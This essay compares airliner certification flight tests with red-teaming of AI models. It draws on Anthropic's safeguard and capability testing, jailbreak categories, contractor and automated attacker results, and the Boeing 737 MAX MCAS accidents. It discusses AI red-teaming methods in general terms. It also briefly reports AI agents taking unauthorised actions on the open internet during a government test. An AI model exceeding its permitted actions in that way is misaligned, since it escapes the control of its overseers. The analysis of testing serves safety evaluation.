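# Test Pilots and AI Red-Teamers: What a Passed Test Shows About the People the Tester Stands In For

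## How airliners and AI models are tested before release, and by whom

A regulator must approve the design of a new airliner before airlines may carry passengers in it. Part of the evidence comes from specially trained test pilots, who fly the aircraft to find out whether it meets the rules. Companies that build large AI models also test them before release, and part of their evidence comes from red teams, who attack a system with permission, often with the help of software, to find its weaknesses. In both cases the result matters mainly for what it suggests about other people, namely the ordinary airline pilots who will fly the finished aircraft and the people who will attack the released model without permission. The value of a good test result therefore depends partly on how the testers compare with those people.

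### Type certification and the flight test

Type certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design after its maker has shown that it meets the rules. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The maker applies, agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them, and has its factory's preparations inspected by the FAA. The tests follow, then the type certificate and a separate approval for mass production. Airliners belong to the "transport category", which must include any multi-engine aeroplane with more than 19 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, according to the FAA's *Transport Airplanes*. The process can be slow even for a variant of an existing aircraft. On 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it had approved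 Boeing's 737 MAX-7 after almost a decade of review.

Much of the testing needs no pilot. Engineers drop landing gear, burn cabin materials and load structures until they fatigue, and read the results off instruments. In a certification flight test, the pilot's judgement of the aircraft is part of the result. According to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order that governs the process, these flights evaluate the aircraft's performance, flight characteristics, operational qualities and how its equipment works. They also help set the aircraft's operating limits and the procedures its future pilots will follow.

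The manufacturer's test pilots fly first. The manufacturer must provide a suitably licensed pilot, carry out its own flight tests and send the FAA a report, which its test pilot must sign if the aircraft is an airliner. FAA staff review the report and choose which tests their own pilot will repeat. They then issue a Type Inspection Authorization, which opens official testing, and FAA pilots or authorised delegates fly the certification tests. For some tests, the FAA agrees to fly alongside the manufacturer instead of repeating them. The FAA's flights therefore check a sample of the manufacturer's results. According to the order, workload limits FAA staff to a small fraction of all certification activity, so they concentrate on whatever seems most critical to safety and delegate much of the rest.

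Boeing's pilots had flown the 777-9, a large twin-engine jet, for about 3,500 hours when the FAA granted the first authorisation for certification flight testing, according to AVweb's *777-9 Enters Certification Flight Testing*. The first flight with regulators on board followed in July 2024 (Reuters, *Boeing begins 777-9 certification flight trials*, 2024). Two years later, the test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours over roughly 1,700 flights, and half of the planned certification testing was complete, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The smaller 737-7 needed 686 flight hours over 441 flights.

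In another part of the FAA, a Flight Standardization Board decides what qualification pilots need for the new type and sets their minimum training. The FAA notes that an aircraft could in principle receive its type certificate and still be unacceptable for operation, so it wants operational specialists involved early. Approving the design and preparing the pilots are separate tasks, and the safety of an ordinary flight depends on both.

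### What an AI developer tests

Before release, an AI developer needs to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Tests for this are called capability evaluations. The developer also needs to find out whether people can get that help from the product on sale despite its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving it.

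A release by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, illustrates both kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report like those developers publish with new models, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under two names. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

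Anthropic ran its cybersecurity capability evaluations on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, because it considered the strength of the underlying model most important for judging risk. In one evaluation, testers gave the model known flaws in an old version of Firefox and asked for working attacks, in a simplified environment without some of the browser's usual defences. It produced them in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic would have learned little about Fable 5.1 itself by testing it the same way, because the filters catch such requests and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's measured skill at cyberattack is therefore close to that of Opus 4.8.

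A low score in a capability evaluation is informative only if the testers have tried to get a high one. Drawing out a model's best performance, through better prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, is called elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that just raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test changes the capability the test measures.

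Safeguard tests check whether anyone can get a model to do the harm that capability evaluations show it could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection for the earlier Fable 5. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation, block requests or answers that look harmful. Staff later search past use for patterns of misuse. The classifiers have a deliberate safety margin, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless.

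A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which release a specific dangerous behaviour. The most worrying kind is the universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a subject area, though the exact threshold varies between studies. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. If that is right, no safeguard test could show that a model is unbreakable, and the useful questions are how harmful the remaining jailbreaks are and how hard they are to find.

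### Who does the attacking

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace red-teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American analysts used the same colour for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. The aim each time was to have one's own people act as the opponent. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call emulating adversaries the defining feature of red-teaming, and they think AI red teams so far do it less well than those in computer security.

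AI developers use a mix of people and programs to test their models, and company staff do much of the testing. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. The company also hires crowd workers through data-labelling platforms for tasks that include adversarial testing.

Contractors also test AI models. Anthropic reports that one firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to obtain working attacks on software with publicly documented flaws. The firm got none from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak. A second firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts, some by hand and some automatically, and could not produce anything an attacker could turn into a weapon.

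Some of the attackers are software. Gray Swan, another outside firm, used its automated attacker, Shade, to try to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 borderline queries, and Shade got useful answers to two of the borderline ones. Anthropic also has an automated attacker, a language model without safeguards that acts as a human red-teamer and can call the target model up to 400 times in a session. In its tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Automated tests are easy to repeat for every new model, but they are a step further removed from real adversaries, because the software imitates a red-teamer who is imitating an adversary.

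Government institutes test both the capabilities of AI models and their safeguards. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. AISI has published evaluations of the hacking ability of models from Anthropic and OpenAI and, with CAISI, an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI also attacks safeguards, and in February 2026 it described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

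These institutes lack the authority of an aviation regulator. An aircraft maker must let the FAA make any inspection or flight test needed to determine compliance, whereas AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI a voluntary collaboration. In September 2026, eWeek reported that Anthropic had kept its latest Claude model out of UK pre-release testing (*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after AI agents in an AISI test, including Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the open internet.

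Bounty hunters are independent researchers who look for flaws in the hope of a reward. Software companies have long relied on them, and many hunters submit their findings through the platform HackerOne. Anthropic opened a programme there in mid-2026 for suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Bounty hunters choose whether to take part and how long to persist, so they resemble real attackers somewhat more than a contractor with a fixed brief does.

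Other outsiders test models without belonging to a formal programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got round the model's safeguards, and it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users until 1 July. CyberScoop had reported at the launch that red teams found no universal jailbreak when they tested Fable 5 before its release. The Amazon report does not necessarily contradict that result, which did not rule out minor jailbreaks. Anthropic judged the Amazon method minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

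### What counts as a pass

A pass means different things in aircraft tests and AI tests. In aviation, it means that the pilot completed the task within the limits, for example by stopping the aircraft in the required distance or keeping control of it after an engine failure. The FAA's order calls for a written plan before the test, with a step-by-step procedure and defined criteria for passing and failing.

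An AI system passes red-teaming when the testers fail to break it, so a pass can also result from a tester's lack of effort. The criteria are also looser than those for airliners. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or how to assess the outcome. For example, Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks in its work on Fable 5.1. According to the system card, the model's answers in one of them were within Anthropic's policy. Of the other ten, six led to no working attack, and four led to one only with a second AI model doing the decisive part. Anthropic does not regard any of this as a serious failure of the safeguards. Its reasons are fairly good, but a stricter judge could have counted four successful breaks, while the headline result counts none.

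A model passes a dangerous-capability test when it fails to show the capability, even though solving the problems would ordinarily count as passing. In this sense, Mythos 5.1 failed the Firefox test about as thoroughly as a model can. A pass also depends on the threshold. Anthropic judged that the same model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it did not pass at that level. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, so it passed at the next level.

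### The people the testers stand in for

A proxy tester is a person whose test result is taken as evidence about other people. Test pilots are proxies for line pilots, who fly airlines' ordinary passenger and cargo services. Red-teamers are proxies for adversaries, people or groups that try to make a system do harm it is meant to prevent.

Line pilots are a selected group. Each has passed a knowledge test and a practical test for a licence, as eCFR's *Prerequisites for practical tests* sets out, and completes at least the training that the Flight Standardization Board prescribes for the aircraft type. Line pilots also want the flight to end well, and they follow the checklist when they meet a fault.

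A manufacturer can even test with line pilots for a while, instead of having test pilots stand in for them. Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026) describes simulator trials of the 777-9 with more than 200 airline pilots over three years and about 70 scenarios. In the final phase, Boeing introduced faults that the crews did not expect and did not tell them what it was testing, so that it could see their natural reactions. The 777-9 is the first Boeing aircraft for which such trials help to show compliance with the newest rules on flight-deck design, which grew out of two fatal 737 MAX accidents in 2018 and 2019. The pilots in the trials still stand in for all those who were not in the simulator, but they come from the same population.

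Nobody selects, trains or licenses adversaries, and no developer can bring a representative sample of them into a laboratory. Some are bored teenagers, and some may be intelligence services. Sinha and colleagues stress that attackers go for the weakest link in a system, whether or not the red team examined it. Attackers can also wait for a new technique to appear or keep trying for months, whereas the contractor's 74 hours ended before the model went on sale. Adversaries do not always have the advantage, though. Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

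A test pilot's safe landing directly shows only that this pilot could land this aircraft on that day. Similarly, when a red team tries to break into an AI model and fails, we learn only that these people did not succeed with the time and methods they had. What does either result show about anyone other than the tester?

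## From the test pilot to the ordinary pilot

When a test pilot has flown a manoeuvre safely, the regulator wants to conclude that line pilots can fly it safely too. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A test pilot flew the manoeuvre safely.
2. The manoeuvre took no more than ordinary skill.
3. Line pilots have ordinary skill.
4. Therefore, line pilots can fly the manoeuvre safely.

Flight recordings establish whether the test pilot succeeded. Licences and type training give fair grounds for thinking that line pilots have ordinary skill, at least on a loose reading of "ordinary". The inference from the test pilot to line pilots depends mostly on the claim that the manoeuvre took no more than ordinary skill. The test pilot's success does not establish that claim, because an expert will usually fly an easy aircraft safely and quite often a difficult one too.

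The classic account of the problem is *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (1969), by George Cooper, a NASA research test pilot, and Robert Harper, a test pilot at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. They call the pilot an "adaptive controller". A pilot who is trying to fly precisely will reach much the same precision in aircraft that handle very differently. In an aircraft that is harder to fly, the pilot has less attention for other duties and plans ahead less, but recordings of the flight path may not show this. A test may also leave out the distractions and stress of a real flight. Cooper and Harper concluded that measured performance could not replace the pilot's own assessment of the aircraft.

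### What the rules require

The US airworthiness rules require that pilots of ordinary skill be able to fly an airliner. Under section 25.143, a pilot must be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even after the sudden failure of an engine. Under section 25.125, the landings a manufacturer uses to work out the landing distance must not require exceptional skill or alertness either. Section 25.101(h) requires that crews of average skill be able to carry out the procedures behind the published take-off and landing figures consistently in service, and that these procedures allow for reasonably expected delays.

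This wording is almost as old as the jet airliner. The US regulations of 1958 for turbine-powered airliners referred to "crews of average skill". They also required that line pilots be able to reproduce the test pilot's take-off data without exceptional skill or alertness.

The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), known as AC 25-7D, describes accepted ways of meeting these rules. The current version includes a first change, with new advice on stalls close to the ground and on tailwinds and crosswinds. The guide is not binding. In a draft second change, the FAA repeats that manufacturers may propose other methods, though it may ask for more evidence or a design change if following the guide would not satisfy the rules.

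"Average" and "not exceptional" are different standards, since a manoeuvre could be too hard for an average pilot and still not need an exceptional one. The FAA interprets the rules in a way that mostly removes this difference. It says section 25.143 is meant to ensure that a pilot of average skill can fly any operational manoeuvre smoothly. For take-off tests, it prohibits exceptional techniques, such as pulling harder on the controls or raising the nose faster than pilots would in service, because these would produce unrealistically short distances.

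Even with a ban on exceptional technique, a test pilot's skill may still help in ways that are hard to see. Regulators and manufacturers deal with this by asking test pilots how hard they had to work, adding time that the test pilots did not need, and requiring airlines to keep a margin beyond the test result.

### Asking how hard the pilot worked

The standard method for rating effort is the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The test pilot flies a defined task and then answers up to three questions.

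The first question is whether the aircraft is controllable. If the pilot would lose control during some part of the required operation, the rating is 10. Cooper and Harper describe a fighter that the pilot can keep under control only by giving it complete attention and restricting the manoeuvres. They do not count it as controllable for its mission, because the pilot has other things to do.

If the aircraft is controllable, the pilot considers whether adequate performance is attainable with a tolerable workload. If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If so, the last question is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. A "no" gives a rating from 4 to 6, and a "yes" gives one from 1 to 3. The pilot then chooses a number within the group from these descriptions, given here in shortened form:

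| Rating | The aircraft | What it demands of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Compensation is not a factor in reaching the desired performance |
| 2 | Good, negligible deficiencies | As for 1 |
| 3 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant deficiencies | Minimal compensation for the desired performance |
| 4 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Moderate compensation for the desired performance |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable deficiencies | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
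| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable deficiencies | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance is out of reach, but control is not in question |
| 8 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation to keep control |
| 9 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation to keep control |
| 10 | Major deficiencies | The pilot will lose control at some point |

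Compensation is the extra effort and attention a pilot needs to maintain a given level of performance despite the aircraft's faults. Cooper and Harper divide the total workload into compensation and the work of the task itself. For example, landing in a crosswind takes work in any aircraft, but if the aircraft also responds sluggishly, the pilot has to correct early, and that additional work is compensation.

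The scale therefore provides evidence that success alone cannot. Suppose a test pilot lands two aircraft on target but rates one 2 and the other 6. The pilot had effort to spare in the first, so a less skilled pilot could probably have landed it too. The second required extensive compensation just to reach an adequate standard, so we should be much less confident that anyone else could land it.

Even a good rating describes the effort of one pilot, who may be highly skilled. Cooper and Harper think each pilot should generally judge the aircraft by his own skill and training, rather than rate it on behalf of others. To show how much skill matters, they recommend comparing results from evaluation pilots "of different, but representative, levels of experience and training." They note an exception in practice, when a research or development test pilot is asked to judge the aircraft for the least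 skilled and least trained members of a group of operational pilots.

The general rule seems to me<br>the sounder one.

 

A test pilot can report how hard he worked to fly the aircraft, but he has to guess how hard a less able pilot would work, and he can't check that guess from his own flight. Testing with pilots of different ability replaces the guess with a measurement, but it requires more pilots and flights.

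The FAA uses a related rating method when test pilots look for pilot-induced oscillations, which are swings sustained by a pilot's own corrections because the aircraft does not respond in step with them. It relies on the pilots' ratings and advises against treating precise flying as proof of compliance. The rating needed to pass depends on the circumstances. In one FAA example, a tracking task at cruising speed in light turbulence, the aircraft must be "satisfactory" within its normal range of flight with everything working. At the limits of its range, or after an improbable failure of the system that helps stabilise it, "adequate" is enough, even though that grade can involve extensive compensation by the pilot. If that failure happens at the limits, the aircraft need only be "controllable".

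It is reasonable to let an aircraft be harder to fly in rarer conditions. But this makes the case that ordinary skill is enough weakest in emergencies, since the aircraft may have passed a test even though the test pilot had to work very hard.

### Adding delays and mistakes

Reaction time is easier to correct for than effort, because engineers can add seconds to a calculation. The best example is the rejected take-off, in which the crew stops on the runway instead of taking off. The manufacturer publishes an accelerate-stop distance, the length needed to accelerate to a speed called V1 and then brake to a halt. A pilot who is going to stop must take the first action to do so by V1. The runway must be at least as long as the accelerate-stop distance, so a quick test pilot could make a runway look safe when it is too short for slower pilots.

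Until 1978, the rules defined V1 as the speed at which the engine fails. This implied that the pilot noticed the failure the moment it happened. The FAA knew this was impossible, and in practice treated V1 as the speed at which the pilot recognised the failure. Manufacturers took the recognition time from the tests, or one second if that was longer, and added one second for later actions to cover variations in service.

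An amendment that took effect in March 1978 introduced a separate engine-failure speed and placed V1 after it, to give the pilot time to recognise the failure and react. It also added two seconds after V1 in which the aircraft was assumed to keep accelerating. To stop a typical airliner, the pilot must apply the brakes, close the throttles and raise the spoilers (panels that reduce the wing's lift), and the two seconds were meant to cover delays in the second and third actions. In March 1998, the FAA replaced the two seconds of acceleration with the distance the aircraft would cover in two seconds at a steady V1.

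At a V1 of 150 knots, the aircraft moves at about 77.2 metres per second, so the present allowance adds about 154 metres. The 1978 version included two seconds of acceleration. If the aircraft gains 2 metres per second in each second before braking and loses 3 in each second afterwards, it would cover 158 metres in those two seconds and reach 81.2 metres per second. The higher speed would add another 106 metres to the braking distance, making the old allowance about 264 metres. But the 1998 amendment was stricter in other ways, requiring manufacturers to assume fully worn brakes and to publish distances for wet runways.

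The same figures show that the allowance does little to cover a late decision. A line pilot who first acts two seconds after V1 needs the full 264 metres. On a runway with no length to spare, the aircraft would run about 110 metres past the end, unless reverse thrust shortened the stop. The FAA states that the delays give a pilot time to carry out the procedure, not extra time to decide whether to stop.

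Pilots from both the manufacturer and the FAA take part in the test to make sure the reaction times are representative, and they start with their feet on the rudder pedals, not on the brakes. The manufacturer must still use at least one second for recognition, even if the pilots react faster. If stopping requires a fourth action, the calculation includes another second for it, or two seconds if one crew member has to tell another to act. Automatic spoilers give the pilot less to do, but the manufacturer may not shorten the two-second allowance because of them.

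In some tests, the pilots make deliberate mistakes. On take-off with all engines running, they raise the nose up to 10 knots too early, and in some runs they pull it 2 degrees too high. The take-off distance must not grow by more than 1 per cent. They also take off with the aircraft incorrectly trimmed, and fly landing approaches 5 knots too slow without adding power to rescue the landing. After a simulated engine failure in flight, they wait two seconds before correcting for it. We can learn more about line pilots from these tests than from a perfect flight, although the tests cover only the mistakes that someone thought to include.

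### Keeping a margin in service

Much of the protection for landings comes after certification, from the rules that airlines must follow. Section 121.195 of the US operating rules lets a jet airliner depart only if it could land at its destination within 60 per cent of the usable runway. An aircraft with a certified landing distance of 1,500 metres therefore needs a runway of 2,500 metres. If the forecast suggests a wet runway, the requirement normally rises by 15 per cent, to 2,875 metres.

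The extra 1,000 metres on a dry runway can cover many of an ordinary pilot's errors. Suppose the aircraft is meant to cross the start of the runway at 140 knots. Letting it float for three seconds too long uses about 210 metres more runway. Arriving 10 knots too fast might add 170 metres to the braking distance. A line pilot could make both mistakes and still have more than half of the margin left.

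Part of the margin makes up for the way test pilots fly, which leaves less of it for the ordinary pilot's mistakes. The FAA's usual method requires at least six landings, with an average approach no steeper than 3 degrees and an average descent of no more than 6 feet per second at touchdown. A manufacturer that makes enough landings to model the results can instead calculate the distance for a 3.5-degree approach and a descent of 8 feet per second at touchdown. The steeper approach and firmer landing shorten that distance. The FAA accepts this method only where the operating margin will apply, so some of the margin in effect covers the runway saved in the calculation. Slippery surfaces and unexpected winds use up more of it.

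Manufacturers can also use an FAA formula, rather than a particular pilot's landings, to calculate the distance from a height of 50 feet to touchdown. The formula is based on the longest such distances in past certifications, and at 140 knots it gives about 1,190 feet, or 363 metres. For the braking that follows, manufacturers must allow at least a second before each of the pilot's actions, even if the test pilots were faster.

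A margin can be useful even when a manoeuvre requires exceptional skill. To find the lowest speed at which an aircraft can leave the ground, test pilots may lift off close to a stall, sometimes with the tail touching the runway and the stall warning switched off. No one expects line pilots to do this, so the manufacturer must choose take-off speeds at which the aircraft normally leaves the ground at least 10 per cent faster than that minimum, or 5 per cent faster with an engine out.

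Rejected take-offs have no general safety factor like the one for landings. On a dry runway, the manufacturer is not allowed to count reverse thrust towards the stopping distance, so a crew that uses it has some extra margin. Otherwise, the line pilot depends mainly on the two-second allowance and the accuracy of the test. An expert's unnoticed advantage therefore matters more in a rejected take-off than in a landing.

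### Where the argument is weak

A pilot can report only the effort he notices. Skilled pilots correct for an aircraft's faults by habit, so those faults may never appear in their ratings. The FAA tries to account for this in its tests for pilot-induced oscillations. Airliners in service had shown these swings even though the measured limits in the rules were supposed to prevent them, and a test pilot can hide an aircraft's tendency to oscillate by easing off the controls. The FAA therefore has test pilots follow a moving target on a display, in a sequence too long and complex to anticipate. The unfamiliar task keeps them reacting sharply and is meant to prevent "inadvertent pilot compensation".

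This deals well with a test pilot's handling habits, but less well with what the pilot knows. In a planned engine-failure test, the pilot knows an engine will fail, and a minimum reaction time of one second can correct for only part of that advantage. A line pilot may first have to work out what has gone wrong. Designers' assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to malfunctions became a central issue after the 737 MAX accidents.

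Ratings also differ between pilots. Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight* attributes some of this to unconscious bias from the other aircraft each pilot has flown, which a standard scale was meant to reduce. The variation was large enough that Taylor and Iliff, in *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, tried to predict it with a simple simulator. Cooper and Harper usually traced large disagreements to poor preparation, such as leaving pilots unsure of exactly what they were rating. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Handling Qualities* therefore recommends an explicit mission and repeatable tasks demanding enough to stress the system.

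Better preparation cannot remove every difference in standards. Cooper and Harper describe an airline pilot who rated some aircraft 5 and 6, or tolerable, for the landing approach. He later remarked that his airline would not accept anything worse than 4.5. They explain that he had answered first as a pilot and then from management's point of view.

The FAA wants at least three test pilots to judge an aircraft's tendency to oscillate, which helps only if someone looks at each rating separately. Cooper and Harper warn against treating the numbers as quantities, because nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. If three pilots rate an aircraft 3, 3 and 7, the average of 4.3 suggests minor annoyances, even though one pilot could not reach adequate performance with any tolerable effort. If that pilot flew the task as intended, his rating may be the most useful of the three for predicting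 how line pilots will manage.

The hardest problem is that "average skill" has no measured definition. The FAA can limit strength in pounds of force on the controls, but its rules have no comparable unit for skill or alertness. Even with a perfect measure, the average would be an odd standard, since many line pilots must fall below it. The least skilled pilot in the group, a standard Cooper and Harper mention as an exception, would fit the purpose better because passengers do not choose their crew.

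The lack of a definition matters less where the rules set a number. A landing margin of two-thirds protects passengers whether or not the test pilot judged the average pilot's ability well. But for handling, compliance with section 25.143 remains, in the FAA's words, "primarily a qualitative determination by the pilot", and an error in that judgement can reach service uncorrected.

Cooper and Harper's remedy was to include pilots with a representative range of skill, and Boeing's simulator trials with airline pilots are a step in that direction. In tests for pilot-induced oscillations, the FAA welcomes other pilots' views as additional insight but wants trained test pilots to make the evaluations that count towards compliance. This makes sense because test pilots are better at provoking a fault safely and describing it precisely. But the finding then depends on what experts believe about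 ordinary pilots, with no results from ordinary pilots that could contradict them.

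## The Boeing 737 MAX: when expert pilots stood in badly for ordinary ones

Two crashes on passenger flights showed that ordinary pilots could respond differently from how the experts who assessed the Boeing 737 MAX had expected. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both accidents, a sensor fault set off a new automatic function, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it judged how dangerous such a fault would be.

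### MCAS and its safety assessment

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches, which also moved the stabiliser, but it acted again five seconds later if the nose still appeared too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it repeatedly push the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally.

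Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause.

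Besides triggering MCAS, a faulty sensor corrupts the speed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which sets off warnings that the two sides disagree. It can also activate the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. On both accident flights the shaking began around take-off, before MCAS activated. Boeing's simulator tests included none of these effects.

Boeing told the NTSB that its assessment rested on assumptions that included these four:

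1. Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, with no special procedure.
2. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots would act at once to relieve heavy control forces, for example by retrimming.
4. Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for the failure.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The third assumption closely follows a passage in an earlier edition of the FAA's flight test guide.

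On this basis Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure should be rare, and it may add to the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The grade determines how much protection the design needs, and "major" was too low to require a second sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). So a belief about how pilots would behave helped decide what equipment the aircraft carried. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator and the grade stayed the same.

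### Four seconds to respond

Engineers need a number for "at once", and that number came from flight testing. When test pilots try out a malfunction, the FAA tells them to wait before correcting it. The pilots typically allow one second to recognise the problem and then one to three seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight.

After the accidents the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that manufacturers seemed to be using this instruction to test pilots as a prediction that line pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

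The NTSB compared this picture with three flights: the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's flight just before its crash. On that earlier flight, the first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds, enough to shift the stabiliser by about 2.7 degrees at the same rate. The crew countered it with the trim switches, and did so several more times before noticing that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain then turned off the electric trim with a pair of cutout switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

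The next crew faced the same fault. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed because they could not trust their instruments. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew trimmed against it each time but did not fully counter the last few movements.

On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began trimming against it about 12 seconds after it began, three times the assumed response time. He may have been pulling on the column before then, so he could have noticed the problem sooner. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. Based on the flight data, they appear to have restored the electric trim by about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated once more, and the nose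 went down.

The NTSB concluded that the three crews' responses differed and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. All three crews did trim against MCAS, roughly as the third assumption predicted. But they did not promptly treat the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a known failure in which the trim motor keeps driving the stabiliser towards its limit. Boeing had expected them to recognise it as one and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. However, MCAS stopped and started, amid warnings that pointed to other checklists. The crew that landed safely worked through two of those checklists as well as the one for a runaway stabiliser.

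### The test pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing had some evidence from one of its own test pilots that four seconds might be too short. The House committee's majority staff found a November 2012 email in which an engineer described how two pilots responded to a simulated stabiliser runaway. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic, a term the FAA normally reserves for failures that would kill people and destroy the aircraft.

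The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should rate the failure catastrophic because some would not. Boeing rated this case "hazardous" because it reasoned that pilots would be trained and would work as a team. It recorded a typical reaction time of four seconds. Between 2015 and 2018 it repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had not known about the result.

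Both pilots were flying a steadily tightening turn, which is outside the range of normal flight, and the danger was that the aircraft would gain too much speed. The test therefore does not show that a ten-second delay would be catastrophic in an ordinary climb after take-off. The result should still have raised concern about pilots' reaction times, because one of the two experts took more than twice the assumed time in a simulator session, where pilots expect things to go wrong. Two pilots are far too few to show which reaction was typical, and there was little reason to think that line pilots would do better.

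Boeing relied on discussion to assess repeated MCAS activations. In June 2016, a test pilot flying a real MAX found that MCAS kept undoing his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not think this was a safety problem. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated unwanted activations and judged them no worse than a single one. When investigators of the Lion Air crash later tried repeated activations in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two that the pilot did not counter.

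### The wrong pilots and the wrong conditions

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a "substantial difference" between test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and how to respond to it, and line pilots on routine flights, who expect no malfunction. The review concluded that guidance written for test flights might not suit routine ones.

This finding covers two separate faults. Boeing tested the wrong people, since its pilots were not line pilots, and it tested them under the wrong conditions, with no surprise and few of the alarms. Inviting line pilots into the same simulator would have corrected only the first fault.

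An experiment cited in the review shows how much the second fault matters. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 active 747 pilots in a realistic simulator on three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they do in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Since the same pilots flew both versions, differences in skill cannot explain the result. If Boeing had tested these pilots with an announced and familiar failure, it might well have concluded that line pilots could cope.

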